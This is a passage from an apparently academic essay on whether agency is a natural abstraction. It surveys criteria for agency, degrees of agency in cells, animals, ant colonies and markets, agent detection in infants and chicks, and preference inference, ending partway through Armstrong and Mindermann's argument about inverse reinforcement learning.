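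Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can also depend on whether the system includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from this process. If a plumber searched for a rock of the right size for a pipe, the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent, because the plumber would have chosen a larger rock for a wider pipe. Where the boundary is drawn matters if an AI's target is the agent's values. An AI that treated the thermostat alone as the agent might protect the thermostat's setting whatever the consequences, while one that included the designers would try to work out what they wanted the thermostat for.

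### Do the criteria agree about humans?

All the criteria can count an ordinary adult as an agent, but only Kenton and colleagues state this as a result. They argue that people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and that we can tell them so in words. Their proof assumes more than this, because it requires an agent to make the best response to every change. Someone who sets off on their normal route to work after hearing that the road is closed doesn't meet that requirement.

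The other criteria count humans as agents only with conditions. Orseau and colleagues' method needs to allow for changes of goal. People don't update their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, so Biehl and Virgo's definition includes them only under the kind of interpretation that also includes the rock. Kagan and colleagues would exclude some human responses, such as those of people with damage to the visual cortex who react to things they are not aware of seeing. The researchers suggest that these reactions are a fixed Class II process, one class above simple reflexes (Class I), and the patients report no sense of having chosen them.

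The criteria agree less about what a person's goals are than about whether the person is an agent. Suppose someone crosses a bridge every evening on the way home. If the bridge is the only way home, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives crossing it at least as high a score as getting home. Kenton and colleagues' method can distinguish the two goals if both are among its variables and we can find out what the person would do if the bridge no longer led home. Biehl and Virgo's definition allows an interpretation in which the person simply wants to perform each movement they make. To help this person get home after the bridge closed, a system would need to know their goal as well as that they are an agent.

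## Degrees of agency, from thermostats and cells to markets

Under most of the criteria so far, a system either is an agent or isn't, and these criteria give conflicting results for the thermostat. If agency comes in degrees, we can instead ask how much agency a thermostat has compared with a bacterium or a person.

Having degrees would not by itself make agency a natural abstraction. A concept can have a natural scale, meaning an order that different minds would all arrive at, with or without a natural cut-off, meaning a point on the scale where something changes whoever is looking. Temperature has a natural scale, since any two competent observers will agree which of two gases is hotter. But there is no natural point at which things become hot. A hot bath is at about 40 °C and a hot oven at 220 °C, because what counts as hot depends on the purpose. Freezing does give a natural cut-off for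 water, which changes abruptly at 0 °C, as anyone who cooled it would notice.

### The cognitive light cone

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) ranks systems by the size of the goals they can pursue. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, bases this on how far away, in space and time, a system can measure events and try to influence them. He calls this region the system's cognitive light cone. A tick's is tiny, because it has little memory and senses only what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin doubts that anyone could get it to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about what will happen to the sun.

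Levin uses "goal" as control engineers do, for the set point a feedback loop moves a system toward, so he can attribute goals to cells. He argues that cells linked by electrical signals pursue goals much larger than a cell, such as a body with one head at the front.

His best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that regrow whatever is cut off. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the trunks in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals, and it washes out within a day. Three weeks later, 25 percent of 593 trunks had two heads, 72 percent looked normal, and the few others had no eyes. When the researchers cut 100 two-headed worms again in plain water, all 100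 regrew two heads.

The researchers first assumed that the drug had not affected the normal-looking worms. They also cut 155 of these again, and 23 percent regrew with two heads. Before the second cut, these worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, stem cells and key gene activity. They differed in the pattern of voltages across the body, and resetting the voltages restored normal regrowth.

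In the experiment, the shape a worm had differed from the shape it would rebuild, as we would expect if the body stores a set point. But Durant and colleagues also describe the voltage pattern as a switch with two stable settings. A light switch has two stable settings as well, so reaching the same end by unusual routes would be better evidence of a goal. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, reported that tadpoles with displaced facial parts can develop fairly normal faces. According to *Bioelectric networks*, a later paper by Levin, the organs travel along new paths and over different distances until the face is right.

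Frog embryos can correct some facial defects but not others. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) disrupted the facial development of frog embryos with one of two drugs. After thioridazine, the eyes and the angle of the mouth were abnormal at first but normal a few developmental stages later, although some jaw cartilage still differed from that of untreated animals. After ivermectin, defects persisted or grew worse, and one cartilage of the lower jaw got worse in every animal.

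Ivermectin might have changed the target or damaged the means of reaching it, as one can turn a thermostat's dial or break the heater. Genes involved in remodelling tissue were slightly more active only in the tadpoles that recovered, which suggests that the drug damaged the means. This evidence is inconclusive, because tissue with a different target would not need to remodel either.

A light cone can also shrink, as Levin thinks happens in cancer when a cell loses its electrical links to its neighbours. The self that the cell maintains is then one cell instead of a body, though the cell is no more selfish than before. In experiments he cites, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles spread like a melanoma. On this account a body contains many selves, each with its own cone, and no level is primary. An observer could therefore measure every cone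 correctly and still not know which self to serve.

### Rungs of control and unity of purpose

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello ranks animals by how they control their decisions. His ladder has four rungs, for which living species stand in as models of extinct ancestors:

- Lizards are goal-directed agents. A lizard hunting an insect keeps track of whether the hunt is working and decides whether to go on.
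- Squirrels are intentional agents, which can consider several possible actions before choosing one.
- Great apes are rational agents. They have some grasp of why things happen and can reflect on their own choices.
- Humans are socially normative agents, who form goals together and hold one another to them.

Tomasello places simple creatures such as roundworms below the first rung of his ladder, because he thinks they respond to stimuli without directing their actions towards goals. His ladder therefore starts well above the bottom of Levin's scale.

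In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. Most organisms come close. Some mice are an exception because they carry a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype. A male carrier passes it to about 90 percent of his offspring instead of the usual half, even though males with two copies are sterile if they survive at all. Okasha treats unity as a requirement, but it comes in degrees, since conflict among an organism's parts can be slight or severe.

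### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*E. coli* is a bacterium about 2 micrometres long. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, at some 20 micrometres per second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a nearly random direction. It cannot steer, but its receptors adjust to the recent sugar level with a delay, so their signal depends on how the level over the last second compares with the level over roughly the three seconds before. If the level is rising, the bacterium is less likely to tumble, so the run lasts longer.

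In a simple model, a cell moves only up or down the gradient, is equally likely to go either way after a tumble, and runs for 1.5 seconds upward or one second downward. At 20 micrometres per second, one run of each kind takes it 10 micrometres up the gradient in 2.5 seconds, a drift of 4 micrometres per second. Levin counts this behaviour as an early use of memory to anticipate what lies ahead. The cell swims about 80 micrometres in four seconds, or 40 times its own length, which gives a rough size for its light cone.

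The cell's goal is less clear. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. The cell therefore follows its receptors' signal, which usually leads to food. If the signal stopped leading to food, the cell would keep following it, though its descendants might evolve to stop. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent is the cell together with the evolution that shaped it, just as the thermostat is an agent only together with its designers.

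### An ant colony

Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with two branches between nest and food, one about twice as long as the other. Ants on the short branch got back sooner, so its scent trail strengthened faster, and soon most ants used it, though none had compared the two lengths. But when the researchers opened the short branch only after a trail had formed on the long one, most ants stayed on the long branch. So whether the colony seems to seek the shortest route depends on the order in which the routes appear.

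Colonies also lack full unity of purpose, since a colony can behave like one agent when it gathers food and like two parties in conflict when it reproduces. If the queen has mated only once, a worker shares on average three quarters of her genes with a sister and one quarter with a brother, because male ants develop from unfertilised eggs. The queen is equally related to sons and daughters. Selection on workers therefore favours investing three times as much in new queens as in males, while selection on the queen favours equal investment. In colonies of the wood ant *Formica exsecta* whose queen has mated only once, workers kill many of the males before they mature.

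### A market as a committee

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function, a single score that ranks every outcome. Everyone affected by a trade in a market has to agree to it, which makes it hard to make money by leading the market through a series of trades that ends where it started. Economists and AI researchers often infer from this kind of resistance to exploitation that a system maximises a utility function.

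Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, both want more peppers and more mushrooms. Someone offers them a change in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. Alice refuses. If the change had already happened, Bob would refuse to reverse it, so the pair keeps whichever state it is in. The numbers come from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which reconstructs a dispute between Soares and Wentworth.

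This differs from indifference. Suppose we improve the offer so that Bob gains three mushrooms. Neither trader objects to replacing the original offer with the improved one, but Alice still refuses to move to it from the starting point. If the original offer and the starting point had equal utility, the improved offer would have to beat both. No utility function fits these choices, and the pair's preferences are incomplete. Yet no series of trades can leave the pair worse off than it started, because every trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

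Wentworth shows that a committee in which every member has a veto can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. Real markets also have a hidden state, the distribution of wealth, so two markets with the same prices may respond differently to the same large offer if different people hold the money.

The vetoes can make the pair miss out on gains. Suppose a second offer would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, who refuses it. By accepting both offers, the pair would have gained two peppers and lost nothing. Soares argues that competent traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers. Wentworth granted that this changed his view, but said that few systems in nature work this way; the pancreas and the thalamus, for example, do not make side deals over energy.

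In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author withdrew the earlier claim. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, while David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Half the time they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David the second, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they agree beforehand to allow both swaps, their averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

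If the second situation is three times as common as the first, David would lose by always waiving his veto. But if he waives it by lottery one time in three, both still gain 0.25. With enough contracts of this kind, the group ends up with complete preferences and acts like a single agent.

A comment on *Why Not Subagents?* objects that the argument applies only to groups that follow one short-sighted veto rule. Other rules, such as never accepting something worse than an option already refused, can avoid the loss while leaving preferences incomplete. The contracts may also fail if the parties expect different offers. So how closely a market resembles a single agent depends partly on how well its traders can make and enforce agreements, and most markets probably fall well short.

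### Whether agency in cells empties the word

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection already explain what biologists attribute to the agency of simple organisms. They see no evidence that talk of agency helps experimental research. A related worry is that if bacteria, and perhaps thermostats, count as agents, we no longer learn anything about a thing by calling it an agent.

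Levin replies to the thermostat objection in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). He argues that real goals, whatever they are, evolved from minimal versions, and that simple feedback circuits are good candidates for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directedness. This argument from ancestry is weak, because a trait can evolve from something that was not a minimal version of it. For example, feathers kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew.

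His other reply is that we should judge descriptions by whether they improve prediction and control. He thinks overlooking a cell's abilities is as serious a mistake as inventing them. The planarian experiments partly support him, because the idea that worms store a target gave the researchers a reason to cut normal-looking animals again. But a critic could say that the idea of a "stored setting" would have prompted the same experiment without any mention of agents.

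Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a more modest defence. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, if we keep its limitations in mind, and they contrast it with a grain of sand drifting in the same current. I think this answers the charge of emptiness. Every object has mass, yet saying how much is still informative. If agency is similar, the information lies in the amount, so the ordering of systems by agency has to be sound.

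### Whether the scales agree

If agency is a single continuum, every scale must put the same cases in the same order. The table applies the three definitions to six cases. The placements are rough, and a dash means the scale does not cover the case.

| Case | Levin: reach of its goals | Tomasello: rung | Okasha: unity of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The air at its sensor, now | – | Complete, by design |
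| *E. coli* | A tenth of a millimetre, a few seconds | Below the first | Nearly complete |
| Lizard | Metres, probably minutes | First | Nearly complete |
| Ant colony | Tens of metres, months for species that store seeds | – | Partial |
| Person | The planet, decades | Fourth | Nearly complete for the body |
| Market | The planet, decades, if it has goals | – | Low |

The colony's goals reach further than the lizard's, but the colony is less unified. The same is true of the market compared with *E. coli*, although one could reply that a market without unity has no goals whose reach we could measure. No single ranking can fit both scales. Levin himself says that the spectrum of selves is not a simple line, and Chai and Railton replace the line with seven dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy, so that each system has a profile instead of a rank.

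Some systems can still be ranked. A person is at least level with a lizard on all three scales, and clearly ahead on two. We could say that one system is more of an agent than another only when it ranks no lower on any scale, which gives agency the same structure as Alice and Bob's preferences. Minds that used the same scales would agree that the person is more of an agent than the lizard, and would leave the lizard and the colony unranked.

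A natural cut-off might exist even without a single scale. Chai and Railton suggest that systems may form clusters in their space of dimensions, and Tomasello's rungs would be such clusters if each one adds a new level of control. If nothing lay between two clusters, different observers would probably draw the line in the same gap, as they do between dogs and other animals. But the gaps among animals may exist only because the intermediate forms died out or never evolved. Levin expects engineered and hybrid organisms to fill the whole space, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room already falls somewhere between a thermostat and a lizard. If such systems filled a gap, a cut-off that depended on it would no longer be natural.

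## How infants and animals recognise agents

Adult scientists drew up the scales of agency, and their habits of thought may have shaped the results. Infants a few months old and newly hatched chicks have not been taught any theory of agency, so if they treat agents differently from other objects, that is some evidence that the division is natural.

### Shapes that chase and fight

The best-known demonstration that people see agents in simple movement used adults. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 described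 living things, mostly people, and all reported that the triangles fought and the large one chased the other two shapes.

Heider and Simmel then asked another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and explain the fight. Half of them said that two men were fighting over a woman, and 11 blamed the large triangle's character. Viewers therefore agreed much more about who was chasing whom than about what the characters wanted. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" because a geometrical description would have been too complicated. On Dennett's test, this kind of simplification makes a pattern real. But these viewers had lived among people and stories for about twenty years, so the film can't show whether people have to learn to see shapes as agents.

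### What infants expect

Infants can't report what they see, so researchers measure how long they look at it. In a habituation experiment, an infant watches the same event repeatedly until they lose interest. The researchers then show two new events, each of which changes something different. If the infant looks longer at one, the researchers infer that the infant noticed that change more. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe a related method that relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that go against their expectations.

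Amanda Woodward used habituation in 1998 to study how six- and nine-month-olds interpret reaching. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes the design. A person reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left instead of a ball on the right, and then the toys swapped places. Infants looked longer when she reached to the same place for the new toy than when she reached to a new place for the old toy. They seemed to have remembered the reach as aimed at the bear rather than to the left. Five- and six-month-olds showed no such effect when a rod or a claw did the reaching.

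Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), used moving circles instead of people. Their 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle, so the jump was no longer needed. Infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight to the large circle, although the straight path was new. Other infants, who had watched the same jumps when the obstacle wasn't in the way, showed no such difference.

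Infants need not think that the circle has desires, despite the paper's title. Some of the same researchers argued in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) that infants first explain actions by their outcomes alone, and only later by mental states. For example, "it crossed the road to get to the other side" explains an action by its outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state.

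Infants might learn about goals from people and then extend the idea to other things, or they might have a specialised system that responds to certain features, regardless of what has them. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested these views on five-month-olds, the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people. The infants watched a box move by itself to one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer when the box approached the object it had not approached before, as infants in Woodward's work had done with hands. The effect disappeared when the box had a handle that extended out of sight, so that somebody might have been pushing it. It also disappeared when only one object had been available at first, perhaps because the box had then shown no preference. The results favour a specialised system, although infants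 can learn a good deal about people in five months.

### Chicks with no visual experience

Babies attend to self-propelled motion within a couple of days of birth. *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that they could have learned to do so in that time, whereas researchers can keep chicks in the dark from hatching until the experiment. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara did this in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (2010). Mascalzoni's doctoral thesis, *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, describes the experiments in detail.

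Chicks imprint, becoming attached to a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching. Mascalzoni showed each chick an animation for about 90 minutes on its first day of life. One oval moved until it touched another and stopped, and the other immediately moved off in the same direction. Adults see the first oval as moving by itself and pushing the second. Mascalzoni then put each chick in a runway with one oval on a screen at each end, and timed how long it stayed near each one over six minutes. Three further experiments changed the animation.

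| What the chicks had watched | Chicks | Time near the oval that moved first |
|---|---|---|
| One oval pushes the other | 102 | 60.7% |
| The same movements in the opposite order, so neither pushes the other | 137 | 45.0% |
| A three-second pause after contact, so both seem to move by themselves | 123 | 51.0% |
| The push, with screens hiding how the pushing oval starts to move | 75 | 45.8% |

Only the first figure differs reliably from 50 percent. If the chicks preferred whatever moves first, touches the other object or causes its movement, that preference would have shown up in the other rows too. They preferred an oval only when it visibly moved by itself and the other did not.

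The preference was modest. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, so many chicks favoured the pushed oval, and Mascalzoni left out 189 of the 626 chicks because they made no choice. The preference also concerns animacy, the appearance of being alive, rather than agency, since neither oval moved towards a goal. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) reports a similarly broad preference. Chicks saw moving points of light placed as if on an animal's joints, and they approached patterns that moved like an animal, even when the animal was a cat.

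### One property or several

These experiments and others like them isolate at least four cues:

- Self-propulsion, as with the box and the ovals.
- Variation in behaviour. Mascalzoni reviews an experiment in which a box went around an obstacle to a target. Infants of six and a half months expected it to take the direct path once the obstacle was gone, but only if it had sometimes gone left and sometimes right.
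- Efficient paths, as with the jumping circle. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* argues that an efficient detour to the only available object is enough for infants to see a goal.
- Contingent response, meaning that a thing reacts to what others do. Twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a fibre-covered blob if it had first answered an experimenter's English with beeps. They also did so if it turned towards its target before setting off, but not if it was already facing the target.

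The blob moved by itself in every version, so self-propulsion was not enough for infants to treat it as an agent. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* reports that several studies have found it isn't necessary either. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, found that infants of about five or six months were surprised when an inert box reversed direction by itself, but not when a self-propelled one did. This reaction requires only the idea that some objects have their own source of energy, which may be all that self-propulsion indicates to infants.

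Csibra, who worked on the jumping-circle study, argues that infants under one year interpret actions with two independent systems. One identifies the goals of actions, and the other identifies what communicative acts refer to. Beier and Carey's (2013) results indicate a further division, with separate mechanisms for detecting that something responds to the infant and that it responds to someone else.

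I think the cues track several properties that usually occur together. In a home with people, pets and furniture, things that move by themselves usually also pursue goals and react to others, so each property is good evidence for the rest. The same kind of redundancy makes "dog" a natural category. But a clockwork toy moves by itself without pursuing a goal, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without moving around. A mind that grew up among such devices might form separate concepts for self-movement, goal pursuit and reacting to others, where we have the single concept of an agent.

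### How much a longer look can show

For most of its history, infant research has relied on small groups in single laboratories. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Its first project confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with babies. The next three had null results or results opposite to the prediction.

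In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants of six and ten months who watched one puppet bump a struggling climber up a hill and another bump it down tended to reach for the helper. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 percent chose the helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed it up. If each group had about half the infants, the standard error would be about three percentage points, so a preference as strong as the 75 percent found in a related 2011 experiment is very unlikely.

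Some evidence still supports the original claim. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in 2026, found a preference for helpers when it measured looking instead of reaching and used a different scene, in which puppets help or hinder with a ball. Critics had explained the 2007 result more simply, suggesting that infants like whichever character they associate with the climber bouncing at the top of the hill. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the preference depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal.

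An infant who does not prefer helpers may still recognise agents, because the infant could see both puppets as agents and like them equally. The evidence that infants expect efficient movement has held up better. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025), 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer when a character took a needless detour. The data were about 324 times more probable if infants expected efficiency than if they did not. The same research did not find that infants understand helping as making another agent better off.

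Looking times are hard to interpret. McMillan and colleagues note that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that few tasks can distinguish between these. In Woodward's design, a hand might draw more attention than a rod to the toy it touches, so infants could notice a change of toy more easily without thinking about goals. This explanation is less plausible for the jumping circle, because both groups had watched the same jumps.

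### Agents that aren't there

People also see agents where there are none. The 1944 film is an awkward example because Heider and Simmel moved the shapes between exposures so that they would appear to chase and fight. People designed the movements, as they did the conversation in Block's lookup table, but the triangles themselves had no minds. Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other women, a version nobody had planned as a story. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a man struggling with Fate, another about an escape from prison, and a third about parents quarrelling over a child.

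*Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes branches that move either because of the wind or because a bird is sitting on them. Mistaking the wind for an animal usually does little harm, while missing a predator can be fatal. Suppose that failing to flee from a real predator is 100 times as harmful to a chick as fleeing from nothing. The chick should then flee whenever the probability of a predator is above about 1 percent. If the probability is 5 percent, it should flee even though 19 out of 20 such alarms will be false.

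False alarms of this kind are more a reason to doubt a creature's first reaction as a test of what is an agent than to doubt the concept itself. How readily a creature reacts depends on what it has to lose, but anyone who keeps watching the branch can find out whether there is a bird. Storms are harder to check because their causes are out of sight, and people in many cultures have attributed storms to gods.

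### Why different species agree

Chicks and human infants may recognise agents in similar ways because they inherited the same mechanism. *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions* (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) dates the split between birds and mammals to more than 300 million years ago. The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* describes the mechanism as probably ancient, with traces in the behaviour of fish. If so, the similarity reflects one evolutionary event and counts as one piece of evidence, however many vertebrate species we test.

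Octopuses and insects could provide more independent evidence. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had very simple eyes, so a similar way of detecting agents by sight would probably have evolved separately. Spiders, which are as distantly related to us as insects, offer some evidence of this. In *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders* (2021), De Agrò and colleagues held spiders on a rotating ball and showed them two displays of moving dots. The spiders turned more often towards dots that moved randomly than towards dots that moved like an animal's joints, so they could tell the two apart. This experiment tested only how spiders respond to animal movement. Testing whether they recognise goals would need something like the jumping circle.

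Species that evolved this ability separately could still have done so under the same selection pressure. *A spontaneous gravity prior* points out that living things can feed and protect a young animal or eat it. Any species in this position benefits from noticing animals quickly, much as sharks and dolphins both benefit from a streamlined body. In that case the concept would be natural for creatures that eat and can be eaten, which is little evidence that it would be natural for a mind with no such interests.

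The conclusion most favourable to natural abstraction is that the division between agents and other things comes from the structure of the world, so any good predictor would find it. Selection pressure gives this some support, because attending to self-propelled things helps an animal only if they tend to be alive. But a better test would use a learner that did not evolve and faces no threats.

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turns infant experiments into animated videos that test whether a machine expects agents to have stable preferences and move efficiently. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues gave the tasks to 11-month-olds and several neural networks. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to move efficiently towards them, but the networks did not match these expectations. These networks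 are far behind current systems, so their failure is weak evidence that learning from data isn't enough. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) reports success with a model that assumes from the start that agents have goals, so its success doesn't show that a learner would arrive at this idea alone. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) also looks at what AI models can gain from concepts that infants acquire early.

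A modern language model would probably do much better, but its success would be hard to interpret because it learns from text written by people who already divide the world into agents and objects, and it could have picked up the division from them. A fairer test would be to train a network only on recordings of moving things, without human descriptions, and check whether it represents the ones with goals differently from the rest.

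## What a preference is, and whether behaviour can reveal it

A learner that had only watched things move might pick out the ones with goals, but it would still have to work out what each of them wants. How to do this depends on what wanting is. Behaviourists about preference think that "she prefers tea to coffee" only describes a pattern in her choices. Mentalists think it describes a state of mind that helps cause her choices but may not always show in them.

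### Patterns in choice or states of mind

The economist Paul Samuelson started the behaviourist programme in 1938 because he wanted a theory of shoppers that didn't rely on utility, which nobody could observe. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and a utility function is just a compact record of many such choices. The programme is attractive because we could derive what people prefer, and how strongly, directly from their choices, as Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

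In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strict version of this. They treat "choice" and "utility maximisation" as synonyms. On their view, brain scans can neither confirm nor refute an economic model, because the model does not describe the brain.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends mentalism. In his view, a preference is a person's comparison of the alternatives in light of everything they consider relevant, and it leads to a choice only in combination with their beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and mistakenly believe that the can contains it.

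Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), argue that preferences are as real as electrons, which physicists also know only through their effects. Economists can use behaviour as evidence without concluding that their theories are only about behaviour. Dietrich and List also reject the opposite extreme, that economists should replace talk of preferences with talk of brain processes.

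### The last apple and the two bets

Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest is a problem for behaviourists. When the fruit bowl holds one apple, the guest takes nothing. When it holds two, he takes one. He ranks taking nothing above taking an apple in the first case and below it in the second, so no single set of scores for the two options fits both choices. Yet his behaviour is not odd, because he likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

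A behaviourist can reply that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. This restores consistency, but such redescription needs a limit. If every choice could have its own description, any behaviour would be consistent and the theory would rule nothing out.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma sets such a limit in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). Critics had argued that the theory is incoherent because it has to mention beliefs. Thoma answers that it needs them only to describe the options as the chooser sees them. On this view, Ben chose "the can that I take to be tuna", and the guest declined "the last apple". Once we describe the options this way, a preference can still be a pattern in choice. This seems a good defence of the method for economists, who usually know how shoppers see their options. An AI without that knowledge would have to infer how people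 see their options before it could infer their preferences.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a harder case for both sides in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several such pairs and later named a selling price for each bet. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that this happens because people start pricing a bet from the amount they could win and don't adjust far enough for the odds.

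Someone who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another can lose money without playing either. Suppose he owns a long shot and prefers a safe bet to it, but values the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. A trader swaps the safe bet for his long shot, buys the safe bet back for $3.50, and sells him the long shot again for $5. He then has the long shot he started with and $1.50 less.

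To a behaviourist, someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other has one preference when choosing and another when pricing, and it is meaningless to ask which is the real one. A mentalist can ask, but there may be no answer, because the person may form an opinion of the bets only when questioned. Mentalism therefore allows for hidden preferences but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

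An assistant built on the behaviourist view would learn to continue the pattern, so it would bring Ben more anchovies unless somebody had described his options for it. One built on the mentalist view would try to infer what Ben wanted to get, which requires some account of how wants and beliefs turn into actions.

### Running reinforcement learning backwards

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores what a program does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because someone who knows that a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely can predict what the driver would want on a road new to both of them.

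Many reward functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, fit the same behaviour. If every outcome scored the same, anything a person did would be optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all the scores or adding ten to each leaves their order unchanged. The rest disappears if we can watch someone who always chooses optimally in enough different situations. If a customer buys tea in a shop that sells nothing else, we learn little about whether she prefers it to coffee, but we can take her to a shop that sells both.

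Real people aren't optimal, so most methods assume that they are noisily rational, with better options more likely but never certain:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the expected utility of choosing c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone with β = 2 for whom tea is worth 1 more than coffee will choose tea about 88 percent of the time. So will someone with β = 1 for whom tea is worth 2 more. So will someone with β = −2 for whom coffee is worth 1 more, because a negative β makes worse options more likely. The usual methods exclude this last case by restricting β to positive values.

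### A cup of tea and three people who would choose it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's competence, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R) and tries to recover p and R.

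Suppose someone offered tea or coffee takes tea. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Score for tea | Score for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Competent: takes whatever scores highest | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse: takes whatever scores lowest | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the scores | 0 | 0 |

The first person prefers tea, the second prefers coffee, and the third has no preference between them. The argument that we cannot tell them apart has five steps.

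1. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the scores and produces that behaviour.
2. Further observation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what the person would do in every possible situation. We can still give a score of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and build the same three pairs. Biehl and Virgo's criterion let in the pipe rock by the same trick. The stakes are high too. Whatever an AI decides to do, some reward function that it can't rule out makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.
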